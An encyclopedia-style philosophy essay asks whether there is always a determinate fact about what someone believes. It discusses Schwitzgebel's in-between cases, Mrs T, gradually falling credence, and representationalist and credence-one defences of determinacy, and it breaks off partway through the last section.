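# Is there always a fact about what someone believes? Determinate and indeterminate belief

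## The question, and the cases that raise it

In the philosophy of mind, belief is the attitude a person has towards whatever they take to be true. This use of the word is wider than the everyday one. In ordinary English, "I believe the shop is open" often suggests doubt, and talk of somebody's beliefs tends to suggest religion or politics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), philosophers' use of the term implies neither uncertainty nor long reflection. People believe that they have heads and that there is a mug on the desk, even when they aren't thinking about these things. An adult can think about only a few of their beliefs at any one moment, so having a belief must mostly consist in something other than having a thought, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

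People believe propositions. A proposition is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. People can also hope, fear or doubt that a proposition is true, and philosophers call all these states, including belief, propositional attitudes. A belief attribution is a statement or judgement that someone believes, or does not believe, a given proposition, for instance that Kai believes garden snails are hermaphrodites. The question is whether every such attribution is definitely right or definitely wrong.

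Philosophers also distinguish believing something from being more or less confident of it. Keefe (2026), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, says she would answer "yes" without hesitation if asked whether London is in England or whether Bern is in Switzerland, though she is more confident about London. On the usual picture, she believes both propositions outright but has a higher credence in the first. Outright belief is an all-or-nothing state, while a credence is a degree of confidence, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete certainty). Hardly anyone denies that confidence comes in degrees. The dispute about determinacy concerns outright belief, including how it relates to credence. A natural proposal is that believing something outright is just having a credence in it above some threshold.

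### What the Determinacy View claims

Most belief attributions raise no difficulty. A few are hard, and in those it is tempting to assume that an answer exists and that we simply haven't got hold of it. The Determinacy View is that assumption made universal:

> For every agent S, proposition p and time t, either it is determinate that S believes p at t, or it is determinate that S does not believe p at t.

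*Indeterminacy and Triviality* defines an indeterminate claim as one that is neither determinately true nor determinately false. This definition is deliberately close to a platitude, since it leaves open whether an indeterminate claim lacks a truth value. Theories of vagueness disagree about what to add to it. Here it is enough to say, roughly, that a belief attribution is indeterminate when all the facts about a person together make neither "yes" nor "no" the right answer to whether they hold the belief.

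The Determinacy View is universal, so one exception would refute it. Its opponents can accept that, for most people and most claims, there is a fact about whether the person believes the claim, and the opponents discussed here do accept this.

Two other claims are easy to confuse with the Determinacy View. Write B for "S believes p at t", and D for "it is determinate that". The Determinacy View is then the claim that, in every case, D(B) or D(not-B). Compare that with the logical truism

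B or not-B.

The truism does not contain D, and it is not obvious that we can add D without further argument. Many people would accept as a matter of logic that a man of middling height is either tall or not tall, while insisting that there is no fact about which. Someone who holds the same view about belief accepts the truism but rejects the Determinacy View, and that combination is at least coherent on some accounts of vagueness.

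An exercise in *Being of Two Minds* (Salmon 1995) shows how little the truism establishes. Salmon, a philosopher of language, stipulates that a person doubts p if they either disbelieve p or suspend judgement about it, and that they suspend judgement if they neither believe nor disbelieve p. It follows by elementary logic that everyone either believes or doubts every proposition. Someone who does not believe p either disbelieves it, and so doubts it, or does not disbelieve it, and so counts as suspending judgement and therefore as doubting it. The theorem is only "B or not-B" with "not-B" relabelled as doubt, though it sounds like a substantial discovery about the human mind. Someone who thought it indeterminate whether Kai believes p could accept that Kai either believes or doubts p, and add that it is indeterminate which of the two Kai does.

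The other claim, about knowledge, is that for every agent, proposition and time, somebody could find out whether the agent believes the proposition. The Determinacy View is weaker. A defender can consistently hold that in some cases nobody, including the believer, will ever be able to tell, and some defenders do. So the fact that it is hard to tell what people believe, or that people often surprise themselves, doesn't refute the view.

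### What indeterminate belief is not

Several ordinary conditions superficially resemble indeterminate belief, and much of the initial resistance to the idea, and some of the initial enthusiasm, comes from confusing them with it.

The most obvious thing to distinguish from indeterminate belief is our own ignorance of what someone believes. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, describes Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch she criticizes a friend's parenting because his daughter uses drugs, and sincerely denies that her own son has any such problem. When he comes in late at night with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and suspicious, and sees through his denials. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in others she would sincerely take it back. Schwitzgebel argues that we could know everything about how she is prone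 to think, feel and act, and still be unable to class her as believing or not believing that he smokes. On his view, there would then be nothing left to find out. A defender of the Determinacy View will reply that we would still have to find out what inside Geraldine produces this mixture. The example does not establish that indeterminate belief occurs, but it shows what the claim means, which is that there would be no answer even for someone who had all the evidence.

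Geraldine is quite confident of one thing in some situations and quite confident of its opposite in others. Schwitzgebel insists that this is different from a credence of about 0.6, which someone might have about an election. When someone simply has middling confidence, it is usually clear whether they believe something. Someone waiting for a fair coin to land has a credence of 0.5 in heads, and they clearly don't believe that it will land heads. Degrees of confidence only make it unclear whether someone believes something when they are nearly sure enough to count as believing it.

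Someone who suspends judgement about p also clearly does not believe p. Salmon's running example is Ralph, who may or may not think that a man called Ortcutt is a spy. If Ralph has no opinion, he believes neither that Ortcutt is a spy nor that he isn't. Salmon concedes that his definition of suspension is generous. A stricter one might require that Ralph grasp the proposition or, as Bertrand Russell thought, that he have tried and failed to decide the question. But on these definitions too, suspending judgement about p includes not believing p. Suspension lies between believing a proposition and believing that it is false, whereas indeterminate belief would lie between believing it and not believing it, where there is no third attitude to have.

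Disbelief is different again, because it is itself a belief, the belief that not-p. This is easy to miss in English, because people tend to hear "she doesn't believe it will rain" as "she believes it won't". Treating belief that p and belief that not-p as separate states also allows for someone who has both. The standard example is Saul Kripke's Pierre, who learned French and English separately and does not realise that the pretty city he knows as "Londres" is the ugly one he knows as "London". Salmon takes Pierre to believe that London is pretty and also to disbelieve it. On this account Pierre is confused, but it is determinate that he has both beliefs. Kripke was more cautious. He wrote that such a case puts our practices of attributing belief under the greatest possible strain, and Salmon reads him as suspecting, unofficially, that both attributions are neither true nor false.

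The last look-alike is belief in a vague proposition. Suppose Greg is a borderline case of a tall man, and someone looks at him and thinks without hesitation that he's tall. This person definitely believes that Greg is tall, even though it may well be indeterminate whether he is. Conversely, it can be indeterminate whether someone believes a perfectly precise proposition. *Vague beliefs and reasoning* (Keefe 2026) sets aside beliefs with vague contents and uses "vague belief" to mean a state that is a borderline case of being a belief. Schwitzgebel calls much the same thing "in-between" believing, where it is not quite right to say that the person believes p and not quite right to say that they don't.

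### The forgotten surname

In his first year at college, Schwitzgebel lived across the hall from a student called Konstantin and fully believed that Konstantin had a certain surname. He supposes that at eighty he will not remember Konstantin at all. In the decades between, he can recall the surname in some circumstances and not in others. Rowbottom (2007) retells the case in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief* and quotes Schwitzgebel on why it is awkward. The belief has to go from present to absent, but "it seems odd to say that this happens at some individual moment".

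In the middle of the decline, there are reasons to answer both "yes" and "no". He can still produce the name when the circumstances are right, and he has never come to think that it was something else. But he usually can't produce it, and a belief he can't reach is little help when he has to address an envelope. Schwitzgebel reports that with many old acquaintances' surnames, he agrees when somebody supplies the name and can correctly answer yes or no about it, but can't come up with it in reply to an open question.

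One of Rowbottom's two objections is that Schwitzgebel has overlooked the possibility that the memory stays wholly intact but becomes impossible to reach at a particular moment, and that the belief ends at that moment for that reason. This is coherent, and if it is true, the surname case does not count against the Determinacy View. But it requires that there be such a moment. In Schwitzgebel's description, access fails by coming to depend on more and more favourable cues. We would need an independent reason, perhaps from the psychology of memory, to think that the last usable cue disappears all at once and that the person fully believed until then.

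Rowbottom's other objection is that even the nineteen-year-old living across the hall would have failed to recall the name if he had been blind drunk or had taken a large dose of LSD. If patchy recall is enough for in-between belief, then he was in between even at nineteen, which contradicts the description of the case. This objection seems less serious, because Schwitzgebel already allows for conditions that excuse a person from showing what they believe, including a general shutdown of the mind. Being drunk would excuse the student's failure to recall the name, but it is harder to excuse the same man's failure to recall it when he is sober, on most ordinary afternoons.

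### Juliet

The case philosophers have debated most comes from Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. Juliet, a white American philosophy professor, has critically examined the literature on race and intelligence and found the case for equality compelling. She argues for it often, sincerely and with some passion, and it fits with the rest of her politics. Yet when she looks out over a new class, the black students never look bright to her. An insightful comment surprises her more from a black student than from a white or Asian one, though her black students make such comments just as often. The bias affects her grading, and on hiring committees she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

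Does Juliet believe that the races are intellectually equal? Her considered judgement, her arguments and her shock at openly racist remarks are all sincere, and they are evidence that she does. But nearly everything she does when she isn't reflecting is evidence that she doesn't, including what surprises her, what she expects of a cashier and which essays strike her as good. Schwitzgebel observes that a plain answer is possible when the purpose is narrow enough. Someone predicting which side she will take in a debate can say that she believes in equality, while a black student advising another on whether to take her course can fairly say "she doesn't think black people are as smart as white people". He concludes that neither answer is adequate as a careful, general description of her.

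Other philosophers writing about similar cases give different verdicts, and Schwitzgebel sorts them into four. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler say that the subject believes what she judges on reflection, and that the contrary reactions come from something other than belief. David Hunter says that she believes what her conduct shows. Rowbottom has her shifting back and forth between the two beliefs, and Brie Gertler has her holding both at once. (Schwitzgebel admits that none of them was discussing exactly his examples, so any of them could decline to extend the treatment to Juliet.)

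All four verdicts are compatible with the Determinacy View. The shifting verdict shows why the definition has to mention a time, since Juliet could believe in equality at noon in the seminar room and not at two o'clock while marking, with a definite answer at each time. Gertler's verdict relies on the point about Pierre, that whether someone believes p and whether they believe not-p are separate questions, and the answer to both can be "yes". So an opponent of the Determinacy View has to show that every one of these determinate descriptions leaves out or distorts something about Juliet, not just that she is conflicted.

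### Mrs T

Stephen Stich told the story of Mrs T in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). As a young woman she had followed politics closely, and the assassination of President McKinley in 1901 shocked her. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Near the end of her life, when asked what had happened to McKinley, she still answered that he was assassinated. But she could not say whether he was alive or dead, and she no longer knew what an assassination was.

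Mrs T's answer is evidence that she still believed McKinley was assassinated. It was sincere, reliable and correct, and it went back to an occasion on which she had certainly learned the fact. But she had lost almost everything that would normally come with the belief, and could not conclude that McKinley was dead or that somebody had killed him. Stich thought that in those last weeks she clearly did not believe it, because a person cannot believe that someone was assassinated with no idea of what that means. This seems right, or close to it, but the difficulty remains for the few years before. Mrs T once believed that McKinley was assassinated, if anyone ever did. She lost the knowledge around that belief piece by piece, and it is hard to say which piece the belief required.

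This sort of case need not involve memory loss. Schwitzgebel describes a milder version, in which a child revising for a test reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 and remembers it, but is unsure whether Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. She will get the date right in a quiz, but she will not infer that Europeans landed there in 1620, and if she pictures the scene she may well picture the wrong people. Schwitzgebel cautions that moving from talking about quizzes to talking about history changes which description of the child's state of mind is most helpful, not the state of mind itself.

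### Confidence that falls by tiny steps

Suppose a woman is nearly certain that her bank opens on Saturdays, with a credence of 0.99. She then gradually picks up slight evidence against this, and each piece lowers her credence by a thousandth, until it reaches 0.5. At the start she believes that the bank opens on Saturdays. At the end she thinks it is as likely to be closed as open, so she does not believe it. Somewhere in between, perhaps at 0.85, she would still tell a neighbour that the bank is open and would go there herself, but she would phone first if a lot depended on it and would not claim to be sure.

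There are 491 stages in this series, counting both ends. According to the Determinacy View, at each stage it is either determinate that she believes that the bank opens on Saturdays or determinate that she doesn't. She determinately believes it at the first stage and determinately doesn't at the last. It follows that there are two neighbouring stages, one thousandth apart, where she determinately believes it at the higher and determinately doesn't at the lower. But no candidate for the crossing point looks any better than its neighbours, and Keefe notes that anyone who puts the threshold at 0.749 must explain why it isn't at 0.75.

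The opposite position, that no single step ever makes the difference, seems to imply that belief at 0.99 guarantees belief at 0.989, and so on down to 0.5, which is absurd. This is a version of the sorites paradox, the ancient puzzle about how many grains one can take from a heap before it stops being a heap. Keefe replies that the paradox arises for "tall", "red" and nearly every other ordinary word, so a general theory of vagueness should resolve it, and it gives no special reason to deny that "believes" is vague.

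The confidence required for belief may rise with the stakes. Keefe describes how someone who happily says the bank is open on Saturday may hold back when it becomes a matter of life and death, even though their evidence, and arguably their credence, is the same. A threshold that varies with the stakes would explain some of our wavering, but it wouldn't give us a sharp line, because we can repeat the series of tiny steps with the stakes held constant.

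### How the cases differ

The four cases differ in what is partly missing, so the vagueness of the word "believes" does not fully explain them. Each would need a different change to become a plain "yes". Konstantin's old neighbour needs a reminder, because his problem is access to something he once learned. Neither a reminder nor more evidence would help Juliet, who already has the evidence and accepts it. Her dispositions conflict, and her habits of expectation would have to change. Mrs T has the sentence ready and holds no contrary opinion, but she lacks the understanding that would make it more than a sentence. Only the bank customer lacks enough confidence, and only she could get her belief back by acquiring better evidence.

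Philosophers disagree about whether these differences survive analysis. Keefe thinks that gradually falling confidence may be a poor description of the surname case, and that belief probably has several dimensions, just as whether something is a heap depends on how the grains are arranged as well as how many there are. Rowbottom prefers a single dimension, and suggests that an in-between state might simply be a degree of belief that is highly sensitive to changes in context. That could be true of Geraldine, whose confidence changes with her situation. But the credences she would have in other situations don't settle whether, on an ordinary working morning when she is busy with a client's account and not thinking about her son, she believes outright that he smokes.

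The variety of these cases makes the Determinacy View harder to defend. A hidden cut-off on the scale of confidence, if there is one, would settle the bank customer's case but not Juliet's, since her problem isn't a slight lack of confidence. A sharp moment at which a memory becomes unreachable would settle the surname case but not that of Mrs T, who could reach her memory to the end. The defender needs either a separate answer for each kind of case or an account of belief that covers them all.

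### Four positions

Philosophers have tried to supply such an account in two ways. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a mental representation with that content playing the right role in one's thinking. If a person either has the representation in that role or lacks it, there is a definite fact about Juliet and about the surname, however messy the behaviour. The other approach is to argue that there is a sharp line between belief and its absence on the scale of confidence. Some put the line at certainty, a credence of 1, because it is the only point on the scale that does not look arbitrary. Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries whose location we cannot know, so "believes" would have one too.

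On the other side, dispositionalists such as Schwitzgebel hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, feel and reason as a believer typically would. People can have some of these dispositions without the others, and on this view no further fact then settles whether they believe it. Interpretationists hold that what a person believes depends on how they are best interpreted, or on the practice of interpreting them. If two equally good interpretations of Juliet differ on whether she believes in equality, an interpretationist may have no further basis for choosing between them.

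## The view that stored representations settle every case

The most direct way to defend the Determinacy View is to find something in the mind that settles what a person believes, whatever the person says or does. Representationalists think that minds contain beliefs in roughly the way a computer's disk contains files. The disk either contains a certain file or it doesn't, however erratically the programs that open the file behave. A woman who believes that there is beer in the fridge has a representation with that content, which leads her to go to the kitchen when she wants a drink. If she only hoped that there was beer in the fridge, she would have the same representation in a different role. Philosophers say that a believed content is in the "belief box", a metaphor that Stephen Schiffer introduced and Jerry Fodor developed. Fodor also held that these representations resemble sentences,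 with concepts in place of words, which would explain why anyone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can also think that the mouse sees the tiger.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, rejects the view but states its strongest form, which he calls industrial-strength representationalism. It has four commitments. In standard cases, someone who believes p has a representation with the content p (Presence). That representation is either fully present or absent (Discreteness). Beliefs and desires cause actions, and beliefs cause further beliefs, because of their particular contents (Kinematics). Each action or inference comes from activating a specific set of representations rather than others with nearly the same content (Specificity).

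### From storage to determinacy

Discreteness does most to support the Determinacy View, but it isn't enough by itself. The full argument needs four premises about any person S, proposition p and time t:

1. What it is for S to believe p at t is for S to have, at t, a representation with the content p that plays the role of a belief.
2. For any representation, it is determinate whether S has it at t.
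3. For any representation S has, it is determinate whether its content is p.
4. For any representation S has, it is determinate whether it plays the role of a belief.

Each of S's representations either determinately has the right content and role or determinately lacks at least one of them. If some representation has both, S determinately believes p, and if none does, S determinately doesn't. The argument is valid as long as the opening premise is an account of what belief is. If beliefs and representations merely tended to go together, a determinate fact about the representation could leave it unsettled whether S believes p.

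If all four premises are true, behaviour is only evidence about what the mind contains, and mixed evidence doesn't imply a mixed fact.

### The theory behind the premises

The most developed defence of this view is Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's *Against dispositionalism* (2017). They are willing to grant Schwitzgebel that, for a representationalist, there is always a determinate fact about whether someone stands in the belief relation to a given representation. They are psychofunctionalists about that relation, so they take the role of belief to be whatever cognitive science discovers it to be. An older kind of functionalism takes the role from common sense, for instance from the platitude that people do what they believe will get them what they want. Psychofunctionalists once had little more than this platitude themselves. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute this to historical accident,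 since the philosophers involved worked closely with cognitive psychologists and hardly noticed social psychology.

Defenders of this view cite several regularities from social psychology. People acquire beliefs automatically. Evidence against a belief causes discomfort, which people relieve in whatever way is easiest, often not the most rational one. A belief grows stronger over time even if the person doesn't think about it, and more so if they do. It also becomes easier to retrieve with use.

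The regularity about how beliefs are acquired has odd consequences. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, describe a "Spinozan" theory on which people believe a claim as soon as they encounter it, and can reject it only afterwards, with effort. The rival "Cartesian" theory holds that people can accept a claim, reject it or suspend judgement from the start. If the Spinozan theory is right, someone who reads an absurd headline believes it for a moment, though few of us would say so.

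Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum base the regularity about discomfort on research into cognitive dissonance. In an experiment that Festinger and Carlsmith published in 1959, participants turned knobs 90 degrees at a time until each was back where it started. The experimenters then asked them to tell people waiting to take part that the study was really fun, and paid some of them $20 for the lie and others $1. Those who got $1 later reported liking the task more, the opposite of what should have happened if a bigger reward made the task more attractive. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think $20 was a good enough reason to lie and $1 wasn't. In their view, the participants who got $1 believed they were good people but had evidence that they had lied for nothing, and they resolved the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

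They also cite studies in which people rank a set of items, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank the set again. The chosen item tends to rise and the other to fall, even in people with amnesia who can't form new explicit memories. This evidence seems weaker than the payment study. A first ranking is an imperfect measure of what somebody likes, and the choice is further evidence of it, so some of the movement could occur without any change of mind.

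In card-sorting experiments that Jerome Bruner and colleagues described in 1956, people who had to make a pile of spades and clubs worked faster and made fewer mistakes than people who had to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, although both instructions pick out the same cards. A representationalist can explain the difference by the extra negations in the way the second group represented its beliefs about the task. A dispositionalist can say that the first group was disposed to sort quickly and the second to sort slowly, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask where those dispositions come from.

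Defenders of this view draw their most striking evidence from unconscious inference. Participants read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and the experimenters then flashed a 3 too briefly for them to notice. This made them quicker to respond to an 8, but flashing an 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3. A mere association between the numbers would presumably have worked in both directions. The asymmetry matches a rule of logic, which suggests that the mind was responding to the form of the sentence.

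Even if all these explanations are right, it isn't obvious that beliefs are representations. Believing might consist in having certain dispositions, and representations might be the machinery that gives people those dispositions. Schwitzgebel (2022) accepts that this could be so in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that we should take a thing to be whatever figures in the best explanations of it, so a dispositionalist who lets representations explain the central facts about belief has already given up dispositionalism. Schwitzgebel concedes part of this in a comment on his post, saying that if a representationalist architecture were perfectly accurate, the case for calling its states "beliefs" would be stronger.

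Even if representationalism were entirely right on this point, the other premises of the determinacy argument would remain unsupported. The experiments find differences between groups of people. These differences give us a reason to think that representations exist and affect behaviour, but not that every representation is definitely present or definitely absent in every person at every moment.

### Fading memories and divided minds

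Representationalists answer the surname case by distinguishing storage from access. A man may still have a representation of his old neighbour's surname when he can't retrieve it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum point out that a representation can be available to more or fewer mental systems, under more or fewer conditions, and with more or less effort. So recall can fade gradually while the representation remains stored. They think the case only seems to lack an answer because it is described in so little detail, and that testing when the man can recall the name and when he can only recognise it would tell us more.

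Moore and Botterill (2023) agree in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, and take successful prompting to show that the representation is still there. But someone who picks the right name from a list may have retained only a sense that one name is more familiar than the others, without any representation of whose name it was. Or he might remember only the name's first letter and rhythm. If memories can decay piecemeal like this, what remains may itself be a borderline case of a representation of the surname.

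*Dispositionalism, Yay!*, a set of lecture slides by Ludwig, summarises another reply from Schwitzgebel. A student learns that the Chinese philosopher Mengzi debated Gaozi in a particular passage, and forgets it over several decades. Unless people never lose any representations, this one must disappear at some point, and the representationalist must explain when. Until it disappears, the view implies that the former student believes something she sincerely says she doesn't know. A defender of determinacy can accept that there is an exact moment when the belief ends, since the Determinacy View doesn't require that anyone could discover it. The defender can also accept that the former student believes it until then, but this is harder, because a representation that almost never affects what she thinks or does seems a poor reason to call her a believer.

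Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain Juliet's case by appealing to fragmentation, the idea that people keep their beliefs in several separate stores, which need not agree. They take an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a certain railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. He had never put the three beliefs together. On this account, someone like Juliet determinately has both an egalitarian belief in one store, which she uses when she speaks and plans, and a racist belief in another, which affects her less deliberate behaviour. Mandelbaum and Ballarini add that a person may have several copies of one belief in different stores, each with its own connections.

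The same treatment gives a definite answer about Geraldine, the mother who sincerely denies that her son smokes marijuana and yet suspects him. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that while she is busy with a client's account and not thinking about her son, she believes both that he smokes and that he doesn't. They also claim to explain why she is so hard on her friend. On their account, hearing about another teenager's drug use activates both beliefs, and she relieves the resulting discomfort by criticising someone else's parenting. The explanation is attractive, but the case is fictional, and ordinary worry could produce the same harshness.

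Moore and Botterill reach a different verdict about a version of Juliet who sincerely says that all races are equally beautiful but responds more favourably to conventional white beauty. They think she has one belief, in tension with an informational state that operates below consciousness and produces her physiological responses, rather than two contradictory beliefs. They compare her to patients with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex and say they can't see certain objects, yet can walk around them. They do ascribe contradictory beliefs to Antonio, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, who feels sure in church that there is a higher power but argues like an agnostic in the seminar room.

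So representationalists who agree that Juliet has some unconscious state at odds with her professed view can disagree about whether it is a belief. More information about what her mind contains would not obviously settle this. They need to know what a state has to do to count as a belief, which is the subject of the premise about roles.

### A billion beliefs about beer

Schwitzgebel's Problem of Tacit Belief starts with Cynthia, who believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. Presumably she also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end. She would agree to any of these claims if asked, and would be surprised to learn it was false. But it is implausible that she has a separate representation for each.

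The endless series of numbers is a slightly too easy way to make the point, and Schwitzgebel doesn't depend on it. Cynthia's beliefs about the beer can also vary in how they specify features such as its location, brand, price and container. With nine such features and ten possible values for each, there are a billion possible contents, most of them nearly redundant. If she had stored even 1% of them, she would have 10 million representations for one minor set of facts.

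The usual solution is to distinguish core beliefs, which the mind stores, from tacit beliefs, which a person could quickly derive from the core ones. Cynthia might store only the belief that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. Schwitzgebel objects that this abandons Presence for nearly all of her beliefs, that nobody makes the distinction when attributing beliefs in ordinary life, and that there is no evidence for a sharp division.

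Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think there could be such evidence. They predict that, other things being equal, people will confirm a stored claim ("there are eight planets") faster than one they have to infer ("there are fewer than 127 planets"). They admit that other things often aren't equal. For example, retrieving an old password may take longer than working out that the universe contains more atoms than there have been Bush presidents. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate the time an inference takes from the time it takes to process the words. He may be right, but the difficulty of testing the distinction isn't enough to refute the Determinacy View.

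Tacit beliefs are the more serious problem for the representationalist. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum write as though people literally believe only what they have stored. This preserves determinacy, but it means that Cynthia may not believe there are fewer than 100 beers in her fridge, even though nearly everyone would say she does. Representationalists could instead count whatever is swiftly derivable from a stored representation as a belief, but "swiftly" is vague, which threatens determinacy. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this rule can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, and can do the same for longer and longer numbers with slightly more effort each time. No number in that series looks like the one at which tacit belief stops. Schwitzgebel thinks most people don't believe that 112 is not divisible by 3 until they do the sum. If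 he is right, quick derivability isn't enough for belief.

He adds that, since in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, anyone with conflicting representations would tacitly believe everything. Fragmentation gives the representationalist a reasonable answer. If Juliet's conflicting representations are in separate stores, her mind may never combine them, and in a few seconds she could derive only some of what logic permits. But this answer makes tacit belief depend on how easily information passes between stores, which is another matter of degree.

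Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, raises a related Problem of Causal Specification. When Cynthia gets up to fetch a beer, Specificity implies that some exact subset of the billion contents sent her to the kitchen. Schwitzgebel finds this absurd. If we say she went because she believed there was beer in the fridge, nobody with a brain scanner could prove us wrong by showing that she really went because she believed there was Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. A representationalist might answer that the scanner would make our explanation more precise without showing it to be false. That seems fair, but the representationalist is still committed to there being an exact answer, and only the theory itself gives us a reason to expect one.

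### Gradual change

The paper also describes a Problem of Indiscrete Belief, which concerns gradual changes of belief and in-between cases. In summarizing it, Ludwig describes a spectrum from whole-hearted white supremacism to whole-hearted egalitarianism. Along the spectrum, racist reactions fade or become inconsistent, and egalitarian ones replace them. The racist belief never seems to vanish all at once, but the representation that supposedly constitutes it must be either present or absent.

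Children's development raises the same difficulty in the other direction. In *Gradual Belief Change in Children*, Schwitzgebel (1999) argues that major cognitive developments are unlikely to happen instantly, so children must often be between understanding and not understanding something, such as that other people can have false beliefs. He complains that research on this topic has largely ignored these states.

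A representationalist can say that access to a representation, or its strength, changes gradually even when the representation itself is gained or lost abruptly. The reforming racist may keep the old representation while it affects fewer and fewer of his reactions, and a child may acquire a new one before she can use it reliably. This is probably true in some cases, but it shows only that gradual changes in behaviour are compatible with an abrupt change in what is stored. It gives us no reason to think that there is always an abrupt change. It also has the awkward consequence that the racist could live as an egalitarian for years while still determinately believing in white supremacy.

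### Whether representationalism implies determinacy

These replies defend representationalism better than they defend the Determinacy View. Moore and Botterill, who are representationalists, explicitly deny that their theory requires a yes-or-no answer in every case. For them, believing something is having a representation with the right sort of influence on behaviour, thought and feeling. A representation might have that influence every day or once in a lifetime, and on the whole mind or only one small part of it. They see no need for a rule about how much influence is enough. They also distinguish having a representation that p from what the person as a whole really believes, which may be vague.

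This rejects the premise that the role of belief is determinate. Psychofunctionalism seems to give us reason to reject it too, though Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't draw that conclusion. A state could fit some of the regularities they list but not others. For example, Juliet's unconscious state might grow stronger with repetition and affect whom she expects to be clever, but cause no discomfort when she meets evidence against it and play no part in her reasoning. A psychologist could describe everything this state does and still be unable to tell whether it is a belief, unless the theory also specifies how many of the regularities a belief has to fit, or which ones.

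Moore and Botterill let a representation's influence decide whether it is a belief, which might seem to make them dispositionalists. They reply with what they call the argument from interactive function. What a person does depends on how a belief combines with their other mental states, so a belief has no typical effects of its own. Most people who believed that a cup contained hemlock wouldn't drink from it, but Socrates did. Someone who believes that it is 6:30 a.m. may jump out of bed or go back to sleep, depending on whether they have a train to catch. And the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has hardly any regular connection with what most people want. Moore and Botterill conclude that beliefs are stored information and that dispositions are only evidence of them. The argument is a serious challenge to dispositionalism, but it doesn't support the Determinacy View, because it doesn't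 settle how widely available the information has to be before the person counts as believing it.

The content of a representation may be indeterminate as well. Moore and Botterill emphasise that the mind stores information in many formats, and that each may have its own problems of storage and access. People remember what a friend's face looks like, how coffee smells and how to get around a city, and much of this information isn't stored as sentences. Suppose a taxi driver has something like a mental map, on which a church is slightly north of a bridge. Does she believe that the church is north of the bridge if she has never considered the question? The map may be too rough to settle it, or may settle it only after some effort. If she stored the information as sentences, we could at least ask whether this one was among them, but a map has no list of sentences to check.

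The case of Mrs T raises a similar problem for sentence-like representations. A representationalist can say that by the end she had lost the concept of assassination, so she no longer had a representation with the right content. But unless some particular piece of her fading knowledge was essential to the concept, there was a time when it was indeterminate whether the sentence in her memory still meant that McKinley was assassinated.

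Rowbottom (2021), in *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?*, argues that even a representationalist view like Fodor's can allow for degrees of confidence without giving up discrete representations, and outlines a theory he calls dispositional representationalism. But if the strength of a belief varies continuously while the representation stays the same, we still need to know how strong the belief must be for the person to believe the proposition outright, and we can't learn that from the presence of the representation.

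In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel poses a dilemma for representationalists. A representationalist can say that anyone with the dispositions typical of a believer has the stored representation, but then the theory has the same borderline cases as dispositionalism. Or the representationalist can make specific claims about how the mind works, but these may be wrong, and they move the theory further from what people care about when they attribute beliefs.

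A defender of the Determinacy View has to adopt a very strict version of the specific option, on which any stored representation with the content p counts as a belief, however rarely it has any effect, and nothing else does. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept conflict with common sense, saying that any empirically respectable representationalism "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription". But even this strict view falls slightly short of the Determinacy View, because memories depend on physical changes in the brain, and a physical trace presumably takes some time to form or decay. Schwitzgebel's statement of Discreteness allows marginal cases if they are brief or rare, but the Determinacy View allows none, so its defender must also claim that there is a first instant at which the trace no longer counts as stored.

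## The view that belief is certainty, or has a hidden sharp boundary

Stored representations don't help much with the woman who gradually becomes less confident that her bank opens on Saturdays, because she could keep the same representation throughout. A defender of the Determinacy View can say that she never believed it, because belief requires certainty and even her initial credence of 0.99 falls short. Or the defender can say that she stopped believing it at some exact step, but that no one could ever find out which.

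### Belief as the top of the scale

Several philosophers hold that to believe something outright is to have a credence of 1 in it. Clarke (2013) defends this view in *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)*. Daniel Greco, quoted in Moss's *Full Belief and Loose Speech* (2019), calls belief "the endpoint of the scale of degreed belief". Clarke compares belief and credence to circles and ellipses in *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (2022), an exchange with Staffel. A circle is a special case of an ellipse, but an ellipse with slightly unequal axes isn't a circle, even if it looks like one.

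If belief is credence 1, the Determinacy View follows, given the further assumption that it is always determinate whether someone's credence is 1. This assumption isn't trivial. Williamson (2020) points out in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief* that the phrase "degree of belief" is unclear and can mean more than one thing. If it is unclear what credence measures, it may also be unclear whether someone's credence is 1. Dodd (2016), in *Belief and certainty*, defends only the claim that belief requires credence 1. This would settle the bank customer's case, but it leaves open whether credence 1 is enough for belief.

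The main attraction of the view is that its threshold isn't arbitrary, because, as Clarke argues, having no doubt differs in kind from having some. Making a lower threshold vague doesn't obviously make it less arbitrary, since there seems to be no better reason for the vague region to begin at a confidence of 0.8 than at 0.79.

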